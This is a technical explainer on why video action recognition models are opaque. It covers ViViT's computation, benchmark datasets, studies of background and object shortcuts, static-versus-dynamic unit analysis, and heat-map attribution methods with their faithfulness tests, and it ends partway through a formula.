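# Why the Predictions of Video Action Models Are Opaque, and What It Takes to Expose Their Reasons

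## What does a video action model compute, and in what sense is it a black box?

A video action model is a neural network that takes a short video clip and predicts which action it shows. It has a fixed list of classes, such as "bowling", "playing violin" or "brushing teeth". It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. (Robot controllers that turn camera images into motor commands also go by the name "video-action models"; they are not meant here.)

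A video action model labels a clip without giving a reason for the label. Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, ran a public model on two ten-second clips of bowling. In one clip the ball hits the pins, and in the other it goes down the gutter. The model correctly labeled both clips "bowling", but its output didn't show whether the pins, the lane, the ball or the bowler's movement had led to that label. Researchers call such models black boxes, a term that covers two different problems. Knowing how a model gets from the clip to the label helps to tell them apart.

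### From clip to label

Chereddy's model was ViViT-B/16x2, the base-sized member of a family of video transformers that Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues at Google introduced in *ViViT* (2021). A transformer is a network that turns its input into a list of vectors, then updates every vector in each layer with information from the others. Chereddy's model has 88.9 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

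The model takes 32 frames as input, usually every other frame of the video, each 224 by 224 pixels. At 25 frames per second, these frames span about two and a half seconds, so for longer videos Arnab and colleagues run the model on four stretches and average the scores.

The model then cuts the stack of frames into blocks, each 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and 2 frames deep. A block contains 16 × 16 × 2 × 3 = 1,536 colour values, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers, called the block's token. There are 32/2 = 16 steps in time, 224/16 = 14 rows and 14 columns, so the clip produces 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 tokens. The model adds a learned position vector to each token, because later computations would otherwise not account for where and when a block occurred. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the list. This token does not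 correspond to any part of the clip and starts out the same for every video.

Twelve layers follow, and each does two things to the list of vectors z:

y = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z′ = y + MLP(Norm(y))

Norm rescales each vector to keep its numbers in a steady range. Both lines add to the existing vectors instead of replacing them.

Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. For each token, it takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token in the clip, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and averages all the values using those weights. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in a key. Each layer of ViViT-B has twelve attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned matrices. Because attention covers the whole clip, a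 block showing the pins near the end can affect a block showing the ball near the start, from the first layer onwards.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

After the twelfth layer, the model discards everything except the class token, which by then has gathered information from the rest of the clip. A final matrix turns the token's 768 numbers into 400 logits, the raw scores for the 400 classes Google's researchers trained this version on. The ratio of two classes' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. For the strike, Chereddy recorded logits of 17.0 for "bowling", 9.0 for "throwing ball" and 6.2 for "playing cricket", which makes "bowling" about 2,900 times as probable as "throwing ball".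 For the gutter ball, the top two logits were 16.5 and 6.4, a probability ratio of about 25,000, so the model favored its top class more strongly for the missed shot than for the strike. Two clips are too few to conclude much, but the logits alone do not show why the model did this.

The model produces that one word through twelve layers, each of which passes on 3,137 vectors (the tokens plus the class token) of 768 numbers. That is about 2.4 million activations per layer and 28.9 million in total. The attention weights, one for every pair of vectors in every head, add another 1.4 billion numbers across the twelve layers.

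### Other designs, and the encoders now in use

Before transformers, the leading video models were 3D convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the clip, each covering a few pixels and a few frames. An activation in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood in space and time. This neighbourhood widens gradually with depth, so only the later layers can combine information from distant parts of the clip. State-space models process the tokens in sequence and use each one to update a running state of fixed size, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the clip rather than its square. Neither design produces the table of attention weights that a transformer does, and both still end in a vector of unnamed numbers and a set of logits.

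A larger change since 2021 is that developers now tend to train a large general-purpose encoder first and add a small classifier afterwards. For example, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The training hides parts of a clip and makes the network predict vectors for the hidden parts from the visible ones, without using action labels. To obtain an action model, the researchers freeze the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train a small four-block transformer on top of it with labelled clips.

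The same few families of encoder recur in recent work. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares V-JEPA with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text, as the visual part of models that answer questions about videos. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) compares its own encoder with SigLIP2, DINOv3 and AIMv2. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) examines V-JEPA 2 and two older models: VideoMAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, and TimeSformer, which handles space and time in separate attention steps.

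This two-stage training makes the model's predictions harder to explain. The encoder learned its features before training introduced the label "bowling", so an explanation of that label has to cover both what the encoder computed and how the classifier used it. The classifier is itself complex, with four transformer blocks.

### What the datasets test

Kinetics-400 is one of three collections of labelled clips that recur in this research. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) assembled it at DeepMind and described it in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*. It has 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, in 400 classes. Some classes, such as the different swimming strokes, differ in movement, while others, such as playing different wind instruments, differ mostly in the object involved.

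UCF-101 is older and smaller. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) presents over 13,000 clips of 101 actions, taken from user-uploaded videos with shaky cameras and cluttered backgrounds. Kay and colleagues point out that the clips come from only 2,500 videos, and that seven clips come from one video of the same person brushing their hair. The best models now classify nearly every clip correctly; *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists 99.6% for VideoMAE V2. UCF-101 is therefore of little use for ranking strong models, but it is still convenient for trying out explanation methods.

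Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) argued in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* that in many existing datasets a single frame is often enough to predict the label. For their own dataset, Something-Something, they asked crowd workers to film actions from templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", using objects of their own choosing. The first version had 108,499 clips in 174 classes, and the second (SSv2) has about 220,000. Similar objects and rooms appear under many different labels, so a model has to use the movement to tell the labels apart. Some distinctions are quite fine, such as the one between "Pouring something into something" and "Pretending to pour something out of something", both listed in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026).

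Assran and colleagues ran several encoders on both kinds of test, training the same type of classifier on each. Their figures, in per cent of clips labelled correctly, show the difference:

| Encoder | Main training material | Kinetics-400 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 83.6 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP2 | images with text | 87.3 | 49.9 |
| Perception Encoder | images with text | 88.5 | 55.4 |
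| InternVideo2 (1B) | video with text | 89.4 | 69.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 (ViT-g) | video | 86.6 | 75.3 |

The image encoders in the first three rows process each frame on its own. They perform about as well as the video encoders on Kinetics but much worse on SSv2. The comparison is imperfect because the encoders learned from different data, and V-JEPA 2's training material included Something-Something clips (without their labels), which may account for some of its lead. The classifier on top receives all the frames together and can compare them, which helps explain how the image encoders reach 50% on SSv2. Arnab and colleagues found something similar within one architecture. Averaging the time steps of a ViViT model, instead of relating them with a second transformer, lowered accuracy on Kinetics by only three points, from 78.8% to 75.8%. A model can evidently do well on Kinetics without much use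 of movement, so a correct label is weak evidence of what information the model used.

### Closed models and unreadable models

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale et al., 2018) discusses both situations that people mean by "black box".

One reason a model can be a black box is that its owner keeps its workings secret. For example, COMPAS scores the risk that an offender will reoffend, and its maker treated the workings of the score as proprietary. Similarly, a customer who sends a clip to an action model behind a commercial web service gets back only a label, perhaps with some scores. The owner could end this kind of opacity at any time by granting access to the model.

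A model can also be a black box to people who have full access to it. Anyone can download ViViT-B/16x2 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, run it on a clip and print all 29 million activations. Suppose that number 412 in the final class token is 0.83. Nothing in the files records what that number measures, and the people who trained the model do not know either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fact that people specify how such a network learns, but not what it learns.

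Complexity only partly explains why video action models are opaque. The last step of ViViT is a linear model, one of the few types that Guidotti and colleagues say people generally find interpretable. It computes each class score as a sum of 768 products plus a constant, so we can calculate exactly how much each of the 768 numbers contributed to the score for "bowling". In a linear model for loans, a list of such contributions would be informative because the numbers stand for things like income and existing debt. The 768 numbers in ViViT have no names, so even a complete list of their contributions means nothing to a person.

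Much of the research on explaining these models tries to supply the missing terms. In this field, a concept is a pattern that a person can recognise, such as an object or a movement, and that researchers have linked to activations in the model. The link is often a direction in activation space, represented by a vector w with as many entries as a token r. The dot product w · r measures how strongly the concept is present at that token. If the link is sound, "the score for pins was high" can replace a row of unnamed numbers. Video makes it harder to determine whether the link is sound.

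### Why video is harder than images

The most obvious difference between video and image models is the number of tokens they process. *Rethinking Video ViTs* (2022) notes that a standard vision transformer turns a 224 by 224 image into 196 tokens, so a video handled the same way gives 196 tokens per frame. ViViT-B/16x2 makes each token cover two frames, but it still has 16 times as many tokens as the image model, and 256 times as many pairs of tokens for attention to weigh. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) says that attempts to work out the internal computations of video models have stayed limited because they require a lot of computation and there is a lack of tools.

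The evidence in a video is also spread over time. Knab and colleagues stress that many actions are not visible in any single frame, and that the concepts involved change during the clip. A transformer makes the evidence harder to locate because it mixes information across frames. After one layer of attention, the token for a block near the start can already carry information from the end. So even if a method identifies that token as important, the decisive event may have happened at a different point in the clip.

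Ordinary language also has few short phrases for the stages of a movement, such as the way a hand slows before it touches a cup, though it has nouns for most things in a bowling alley. Knab and colleagues took a Perception Encoder, which can score how well a picture matches a piece of text, and used it to match clips directly to the written class names without further training. It was right 74.6% of the time on UCF-101 but only 2.2% on SSv2, where guessing among 174 classes would give about 0.6%. The procedure may explain part of the low SSv2 score, because it split each clip into windows and took a majority vote, so the encoder never scored a longer movement as a whole. Still, the encoder seems to recognize actions like "playing violin" much better than ones like "putting something onto something".

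Li and colleagues describe a subtler difficulty, which they call the coupling problem. They define a static feature as a direction whose score can be worked out from a single frame, and a temporal feature as one whose score requires several. A ball moving left appears in a series of positions, so a model might have a feature for leftward motion, or it might only have many features for "ball at this position" that become active in the right order. These two cases can look identical from outside. Even if a simple classifier can read the ball's speed from the activations, the model may not have a motion feature, because the classifier could be combining position features.

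This matters for explanations because a label such as "throwing motion" is the same in both cases. Li and colleagues found temporal features in VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, but they needed synthetic clips of a white ball on a grey background so that nothing else could vary, a control that natural video doesn't provide.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most explanation methods for video action models are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model already trained without regard to explanation. The alternative is to design a model that decides in an understandable way from the start. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of a good explanation, which apply to both approaches and well beyond language models. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model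 reached its prediction.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces reasons for a model's decisions. Those reasons will sound right because the generator learned to imitate human ones, but nothing makes them reflect the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge who sees a recidivism score with a convincing but false rationale may be worse off than one who sees the score alone.

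Several natural ways of checking explanations don't measure whether they are faithful to how the model decides. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only plausibility, since they don't already know how the model works. Comparing it with the correct answer also fails, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should look mistaken. Even unfaithful explanations can help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over a text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would do better at their task, although the maps contain nothing about how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of claims that a model is interpretable by design, and ask for the same tests there.

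A proper test must involve the model itself, which requires an assumption about what its "reasoning" consists of. For heat maps, the usual assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. One can then erase the highest-scoring parts and see whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg use this assumption to organise the literature without endorsing it. It looks particularly doubtful for video, because movement is a relation between frames, and removing one frame can change what the others show.

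They also recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so with enough effort a critic can nearly always find an input on which it is wrong. A method could well be faithful enough for "playing violin" but useless for telling pouring from pretending to pour.

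## What can a correct label hide?

A video action model that labels a clip "baseball swing" may have relied on the swing, the player's jersey or the field. As long as all three appear together, the label is correct whichever one the model used. Ordinary accuracy scores can't show which it was, because test clips usually come from the same sources as the training clips and contain the same combinations.

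Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, built a small version of this situation. They paired four movements from Something-Something (moving something up or down, pushing it left to right or right to left) with four objects (a book, a remote, a glass and a bottle). They trained a model on only four of the sixteen pairs, so that each movement always came with the same object. In those pairs, recognising the object is enough to get the movement right. On other pairs, the model still recognised most of the objects, but its accuracy on movements fell below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that couldn't detect the movement would score about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the model was picking the movement that had gone with the object in training.

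The model in this experiment started from CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions. A network that started from random weights behaved the same way, so the shortcut can't be due to CLIP's earlier training.

### Changing the clip and comparing the answers

To find out which evidence a model uses, researchers have to separate cues that usually appear together. Four common tests do this by altering the clip, and none requires access to the model's internals.

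| Change | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Play the clip backwards | The direction of time was not needed. That is a mistake for "opening a door" but fine for "brushing teeth". | The order of the frames affected the answer. |
| Shuffle the frames | The content of the separate frames was enough. | The order mattered, or the jumps between frames disturbed the model. |
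| Freeze one frame | That frame was enough. | The model needed movement, or something visible only in other frames. |
| Replace the background | The people and objects in front were enough. | The background contributed, or the edited clip looked too unlike real video. |

A cue can be enough to produce a label without the model having used it. If the swing and the field are each enough for "baseball swing", the answer can stay the same when either one is removed, even though both contributed to the original score. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because any edit that removes one cue makes something else in the video unnatural.

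The reversal test depends heavily on the choice of clips. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) recounts an experiment in which people judged 39% of reversed clips to be running forwards, but only 9% of forward clips to be reversed, so evidently many clips look natural in both directions. *ArrowGEV* (2026) therefore uses events whose meaning reverses with the clip, such as opening a door. Its pilot study asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a video-language model (a language model that also takes video as input and answers in words), to mark when the event happened. The model still marked "opening a door" in reversed clips, where the door only closes. The prompt implies that the event occurs, so some of these answers may be compliance with the prompt. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about such models and proposes a training method that rewards them for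 interpreting forward and reversed clips differently.

### Replacing the background: SCUBA and SCUFO

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, made the most systematic background test. They started with 910 UCF-101 test clips for which human annotators had outlined the people in every frame. For each clip they picked five new backgrounds from each of three sources: photographs of places, computer-generated pictures of scenes in random artistic styles, and plain patterns of wavy stripes. Each frame of the new clip is

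x̂ₜ = mₜ ⊙ xₜ + (1 − mₜ) ⊙ z

where xₜ is the original frame, mₜ is a mask with 1 at the pixels inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, z is the new background and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is 13,650 clips in which the original people move in front of a still picture. This is UCF-101-SCUBA. The researchers made similar sets from Kinetics-400 and from HMDB51, another collection of human actions, using automatic outlines for Kinetics.

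A companion set, SCUFO, repeats one random frame from each SCUBA clip for the clip's whole length. These clips have no movement and no useful background, so a model can only get to the right label from things like clothing, equipment and posture. A high score on SCUFO therefore suggests that the model relies on the static foreground.

On UCF-101, the accuracy of Swin-T, a small video transformer, fell from 96.2% on the ordinary test clips to 42.3% on SCUBA. The accuracy of TSM, a convolutional network, fell from 94.6% to 25.6%. To check that the actions were still visible, Li and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the moving parts of a clip showed the labelled action, and the majority said yes for 96.15% of the UCF-101-SCUBA clips. The workers had an easier task than the models, since they only had to confirm a label rather than choose among 101. The outlines also covered people, so some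 useful equipment may have disappeared with the background. Swin-T's 54-point drop therefore should not be attributed entirely to reliance on scenery.

Comparing networks that differ only in their training avoids much of this problem, because they all face the same artificial clips. These are results for Swin-T on UCF-101, in per cent:

| Training method | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO |
|---|---|---|---|
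| Standard | 96.2 | 42.3 | 5.8 |
| SDN (penalises recognition of the scene) | 95.8 | 39.3 | 3.0 |
| ActorCutMix (pastes actors onto other backgrounds) | 95.9 | 58.6 | 11.9 |
| StillMix (blends in frozen frames from other clips) | 96.0 | 58.2 | 3.4 |

The four networks differ by at most half a point on ordinary clips but by up to 19 points on SCUBA. ActorCutMix made the network more robust to new backgrounds but doubled its score on frozen frames, so part of the improvement may have come from relying more on what people wear or hold. StillMix, Li and colleagues' own method, blends each training clip with a frozen frame that a single-frame classifier can easily label, and keeps the moving clip's label. Cues in the frozen frame then no longer help predict the label, wherever in the frame they appear.

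The Kinetics results also show how often a correct label depended on movement. Swin-T was right on 41.7% of the SCUBA clips, but only 25.9% of the clips were right when moving and wrong when frozen. On the other 15.8%, about three in eight of its correct answers, Swin-T was also right when given a single still frame on an irrelevant background.

### When the object predicts the verb

Objects are harder to deal with than backgrounds because they are often part of the action, as a drawer is in "closing a drawer". Ahn and colleagues handled this by training on some verb-object pairs and testing on others, with every verb and every object appearing somewhere in training. Their main dataset, drawn from Something-Something, has 161 verbs and 248 objects, but its clips cover only 12.8% of the possible pairs.

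They tested C2C, a leading method for this task. With CLIP as its encoder, C2C correctly labelled 46.3% of clips showing pairs from training and 30.1% of clips showing new pairs. With InternVideo2, an encoder trained on video, the figures were 51.5% and 39.5%. The lower accuracy on new pairs doesn't by itself prove that the model guesses verbs from objects, since with CLIP its accuracy fell more on objects than on verbs.

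The pattern of errors is better evidence. By the end of training, 63% of the wrong answers on new pairs were pairs from the training set, up from 53% early on, although such pairs are a small minority of the possible answers. C2C got 60 clips of "closing drawer", one of the new pairs, wrong and labelled 31 of them "opening drawer". (These counts come from the paper's table; its text gives the share as 36%.) "Opening" was the most common verb for drawers in the training data.

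Ahn and colleagues also reversed the order of the frame features inside C2C and compared the resulting verb vector with the original. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92. Their own training method lowered it to −0.79, but the method explicitly penalises this similarity, so the drop only confirms that the penalty worked. The rise in accuracy on verbs in new pairs, from 54.4% to 59.0%, matters more.

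### When the information is there but the answer is wrong

In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed video-language models a single shape moving left, right, up or down and asked for the direction, with four options in random order. Most of the models did well on questions about the object's appearance, but LLaVA-Video-7B got the direction right only 27.6% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best on direction, with 69.5%. The closed models tested, GPT-4o (46.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (58.1%), are well behind those in use in late 2026, so we can infer little about current commercial systems from these figures.

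LLaVA-Video's activations carry the direction of motion, even though its answers suggest that it can't detect motion. Lee and colleagues showed this with linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's activations carry some piece of information. A probe on the vision encoder's output recovered the direction 99.8% of the time, and a probe inside the language model, at the position that produces the answer, still recovered it about 95% of the time. The information was therefore present close to the output but didn't determine the answer.

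Because of the coupling problem that Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich describe, the probe's success doesn't prove that the encoder has a feature for motion itself. Either way, the probe shows only that the information is present, and the tests on altered clips show that it had almost no effect on the answer.

Training on 100,000 synthetic examples raised the score on simple shapes to 99.7%, but the same model reached only 61.0% on cut-out objects moving over natural scenes. In these harder clips, the internal signal for each direction of motion pointed the same way as it did for simple shapes but was weaker. Boosting it to its usual strength raised the score by up to 15.5 points. The boost used each clip's true direction, so it can help diagnose the problem but can't fix it.

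### Kowal's method: static and dynamic units

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, had earlier proposed a general way to look inside a model for both static information, which can come from a single frame, and dynamic information, which requires several. Their method examines a layer's units, or channels. Each unit is one feature that the layer computes throughout the clip, and averaging its activations over the whole clip gives one number for that clip.

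The method then needs pairs of clips that share only one kind of information. For a dynamic pair, the researchers repaint the same video in two artistic styles, which changes its colours and textures but keeps its movement. For a static pair, they keep the style and shuffle the frames, which destroys the movement but leaves each frame unchanged.

They run many such pairs through the model. For unit i and factor F (static or dynamic), they compute the correlation between the unit's values on the first and second clips of the pairs:

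sᵢ(F) = Cov(z₁(i), z₂(i)) / √(Var(z₁(i)) · Var(z₂(i)))

Here z₁(i) and z₂(i) are the unit's values on the two clips. A unit that responds to green grass keeps its value when the frames are shuffled but not when the grass turns purple, so it has a high static score and a low dynamic one. The correlation is a proxy for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which increases with ρ when ρ is positive.

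Each unit falls into one of four groups. It is static if only its static score exceeds 0.5, dynamic if only its dynamic score does, joint if both do, and residual if neither does. The share of units in each group describes the layer.

Kowal and colleagues also use a second measure for a whole layer. Let S(F) be the average correlation over its units. (The printed formula has a sum, but only an average fits the value of 1 that they give for pairs of identical clips.) The number of units assigned to factor F, out of N in the layer, is

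N(F) = N · exp(S(F)) / [exp(S(static)) + exp(S(dynamic)) + exp(S(identical))]

These percentages are easy to misread as counts. Identical pairs always score 1 and take their own share of the total, so a layer with perfect static correlation and no dynamic correlation would come out as 42% static and 16% dynamic, not 100% and 0%. Small differences in these percentages can therefore be substantial.

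### What the method found

The first study covered the leading designs of its time, trained on Kinetics-400. Nearly all the single-stream networks were biased towards static information. I3D, a 3D convolutional network, had about the same dynamic share as C2D, which applies 2D filters to the frames. The exception was a network built to take in many closely spaced frames, which Kowal's group calls FastOnly. SlowFast combines such a fast branch with a slow one that takes fewer frames, and passes information from the fast branch to the slow one. Its fast branch had many dynamic units, and the connection raised the slow branch's dynamic share by about three percentage points.

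The choice of training data also mattered. The table gives the layer measure, in per cent, for the last layer of two networks. SlowOnly is the slow branch on its own.

| Training data | SlowOnly: static / dynamic | FastOnly: static / dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4 / 21.4 | 30.9 / 27.3 |
| Diving48 | 34.0 / 23.1 | 27.3 / 23.8 |
| SSv2 | 32.6 / 23.6 | 23.0 / 28.5 |

The SSv2 row comes from *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study. The first version had 30.7 / 28.2 and 21.9 / 31.6, which makes the lean towards movement look stronger. On the scale above, SlowOnly's Kinetics figures correspond to average correlations of about 0.95 for static pairs and 0.37 for dynamic pairs.

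Diving48 is a collection of competitive dives that differ by as little as one flip, and its makers designed it to require attention to movement. Surprisingly, the networks trained on it were about as static as those trained on Kinetics. To check this, Kowal and colleagues trained and tested networks entirely on shuffled clips, which also answers the objection that shuffling merely confuses a network used to smooth video. The networks kept most of their accuracy on Diving48 and Kinetics and lost considerably more on SSv2.

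In the extended study, Kowal and colleagues found mainly static and joint units in two transformers, MViT and TimeSformer, and hardly any purely dynamic ones. They suggest that self-attention may mix static and dynamic information too thoroughly for specialised units to form. Another possibility is that some joint units detect shape instead of movement. Repainting a video leaves outlines mostly intact, so a unit that detects the shape of a bat in single frames would respond similarly after both the repainting and the shuffling, and would count as joint without responding to movement. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that shape confounds the two factors.

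The extended study also tested whether the units matter for predictions. In a SlowFast network trained on SSv2, switching off the 70% of units with the highest dynamic scores lowered accuracy by about five points more than switching off the 70% with the highest static scores. A second experiment makes the shares look less informative, because networks can evidently be about equally accurate while encoding very different information. Repeatedly switching off static units during training raised the dynamic share in the last layer of one network, trained on Something-Something clips, from 10.7% to 80.0%, while its accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.0%.

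These action models all learned from labelled clips. Encoders trained without labels, such as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, have been tested in other ways. V-JEPA 2's high score on SSv2 and the temporal features that Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich found in both encoders suggest that they carry a good deal of dynamic information. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier on a frozen VideoMAE encoder reached 86.6% on Chiral SSv2, a direction-sensitive selection of clips. Some released versions of VideoMAE were trained further with labels, so this score may not be due to self-supervision alone. The score also shows only that a classifier trained on such clips can detect direction from the encoder's output, and a "bowling" classifier on the same encoder could still rely on the lane.

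### From average reliance to a single prediction

Each of these tests starts with a factor the researchers chose, such as time order, scenery, objects or painting style, so it can miss factors they did not think of. Training on Diving48 produced many residual units, which followed neither the static nor the dynamic content of the pairs. Kowal and colleagues take this as a sign that other factors are involved, but their method cannot identify them.

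The results are also averages. Swin-T's fall from 96.2% to 42.3% does not show which of its correct labels depended on the background, and a correlation across many pairs of clips cannot be calculated for a single clip. One could test the baseball clip by replacing the field fifteen times. If the label never changed, the field was not necessary for it, but the label could still have depended on the jersey, the bat or the swing.

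## What do heat maps over a video show, and how far can they be trusted?

An attribution map gives each region and frame of a clip a score for its influence on the predicted label. A heat map shows these scores as colours over the video. For the baseball clip, the bat might be red and the field and jersey grey, which would suggest that the model relied on the bat. One heat map does not settle what the model used, though, because researchers calculate the scores with different formulas, which can give different maps for the same clip and label.

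### Maps from activations and gradients

Grad-CAM starts from the activations of one late layer. Let Aₖ(p) be the value of channel k at position p, where a position is a place in the frame at a certain moment, and let s be the logit of the class to explain. The gradient ∂s/∂Aₖ(p) measures how fast the logit would rise if that one activation rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all P positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative totals to zero:

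wₖ = (1/P) Σₚ ∂s/∂Aₖ(p)

M(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p))

Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, it can highlight the wrong region. Suppose there are only two positions, the bat and the fence behind it, and one channel with the value 1 at both. The gradient is +2 at the bat and −1 at the fence, so the channel's weight is their average, +0.5. Grad-CAM then colours the fence as evidence for "baseball swing", although a higher activation there would lower the score.

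HiResCAM, one of seven methods that Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared on breast scans, avoids this by multiplying activation and gradient at each position before adding up the channels. Layer-CAM also works position by position, but counts only positive gradients:

M(p) = max(0, Σₖ max(0, ∂s/∂Aₖ(p)) · Aₖ(p))

Saliency Tubes is an early method for 3D convolutional networks. It weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their importance for the predicted class, then stretches the result to the size of the clip.

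Integrated gradients works on the pixels themselves. Its purpose is to deal with scores that have levelled off. If brightening a pixel raises the logit only until the pixel is half bright, the gradient at full brightness is zero, even though the pixel contributed. The method therefore follows a straight line from a baseline clip b, often all black, to the real clip x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

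IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The scores of all pixels then add up to s(x) − s(b), a property called completeness. The choice of baseline affects the heat map because any pixel that equals the baseline scores zero, as a black bat does when the baseline is black.

### Maps from masking

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. They cover parts of the clip, run the model again and compare the scores. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, adapted six of them to video. Occlusion slides a block through the clip and records how far the score falls. RISE covers a random half of the regions, thousands of times, and gives each region the average score of the runs in which it stayed visible. LIME uses similar random masks but fits a linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible regions, and each region's coefficient becomes its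 importance. SHAP averages the effect of adding a region over every possible set J of other regions:

Φⱼ = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J))

Here d is the number of regions and v(J) is the score with only the regions in J visible.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose the logit for "baseball swing" is 8 for the whole clip, 6 with either the bat or the field covered, and 0 with both covered. Occlusion gives the bat and the field 2 points each, because either one can largely stand in for the other. SHAP gives them 4 each, the average of the 6 points a region adds when it is uncovered first and the 2 it adds when it is uncovered second. Someone who read the occlusion map as a list of everything the model used would badly underestimate both regions.

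There are 2ᵈ combinations of d regions, so testing every combination of individual pixels is infeasible, and even the RISE experiments used 4,000 or 8,000 masks for a single image. Researchers therefore group pixels into larger regions, which limits what the map can show. Gaya-Morey and colleagues note that when regions follow a moving object through the whole clip, each region has the same score in every frame, so the map can't show which moments mattered.

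In *Here comes the SAM*, Paiva, Teixeira and Teichrieb used 30 Kinetics clips to compare heat maps built from small patches of similar colour with maps built from whole objects outlined by a segmentation model. For a clip of tap dancing, the patches highlighted the shoes and the objects highlighted the whole dancer. They call the whole-object maps more faithful because the dance involves the full body. But when they removed the highlighted regions, TimeSformer's score fell faster with the patches (an average of 0.48, against 0.54 with whole objects), which suggests that the patch maps were more faithful. Two other models showed the same pattern. The whole dancer is a more plausible explanation, but the shoes alone may have been enough for the model's prediction.

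Other methods search for the best mask instead of testing random ones. STEP, for example, adjusts a mask step by step until a small visible part of the clip is enough for the model to make the same prediction.

### Maps from attention and relevance propagation

A transformer already computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so it is tempting to use these weights as the explanation. Attention rollout combines them across layers:

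R = Âₙ · Âₙ₋₁ ⋯ Â₁, with Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

Aₗ is layer l's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix I represents the copy of each token that the layer passes on. The class token's row of R contains a share for each part of the clip. These shares are the same whichever class we want to explain, and they leave out the content that attention moves and what the MLPs do.

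Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models*, tested attention weights in models that estimate the colour of the light in a video. In one test they replaced the learned weights with random ones, because if accuracy doesn't suffer, the learned weights can hardly explain the output. The attention weights failed the faithfulness tests, but another kind of weight, which the network learned together with its colour estimates, passed. Action recognition is a different task, so these results are only a reason for caution.

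Relevance propagation starts with the logit and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. If unit j has activation aⱼ and feeds unit k with weight wⱼₖ, the basic rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼ wⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢₖ) · Rₖ

so each unit receives a share of the relevance in proportion to what it supplied. Places where a network multiplies activations together need special rules. MambaLRP provides such rules for Mamba, the type of state-space model on which the video model VideoMamba is built.

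### Scoring a map by removing what it highlights

Researchers usually score heat maps with two versions of the erasure test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. In deletion, they remove the highest-scoring parts first and watch the class score fall. In insertion, they start from an empty clip and restore the highest-scoring parts first. A faithful map should make the score drop quickly in the first case and rise quickly in the second. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give one common summary of the deletion curve:

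AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], for k = 1 to L

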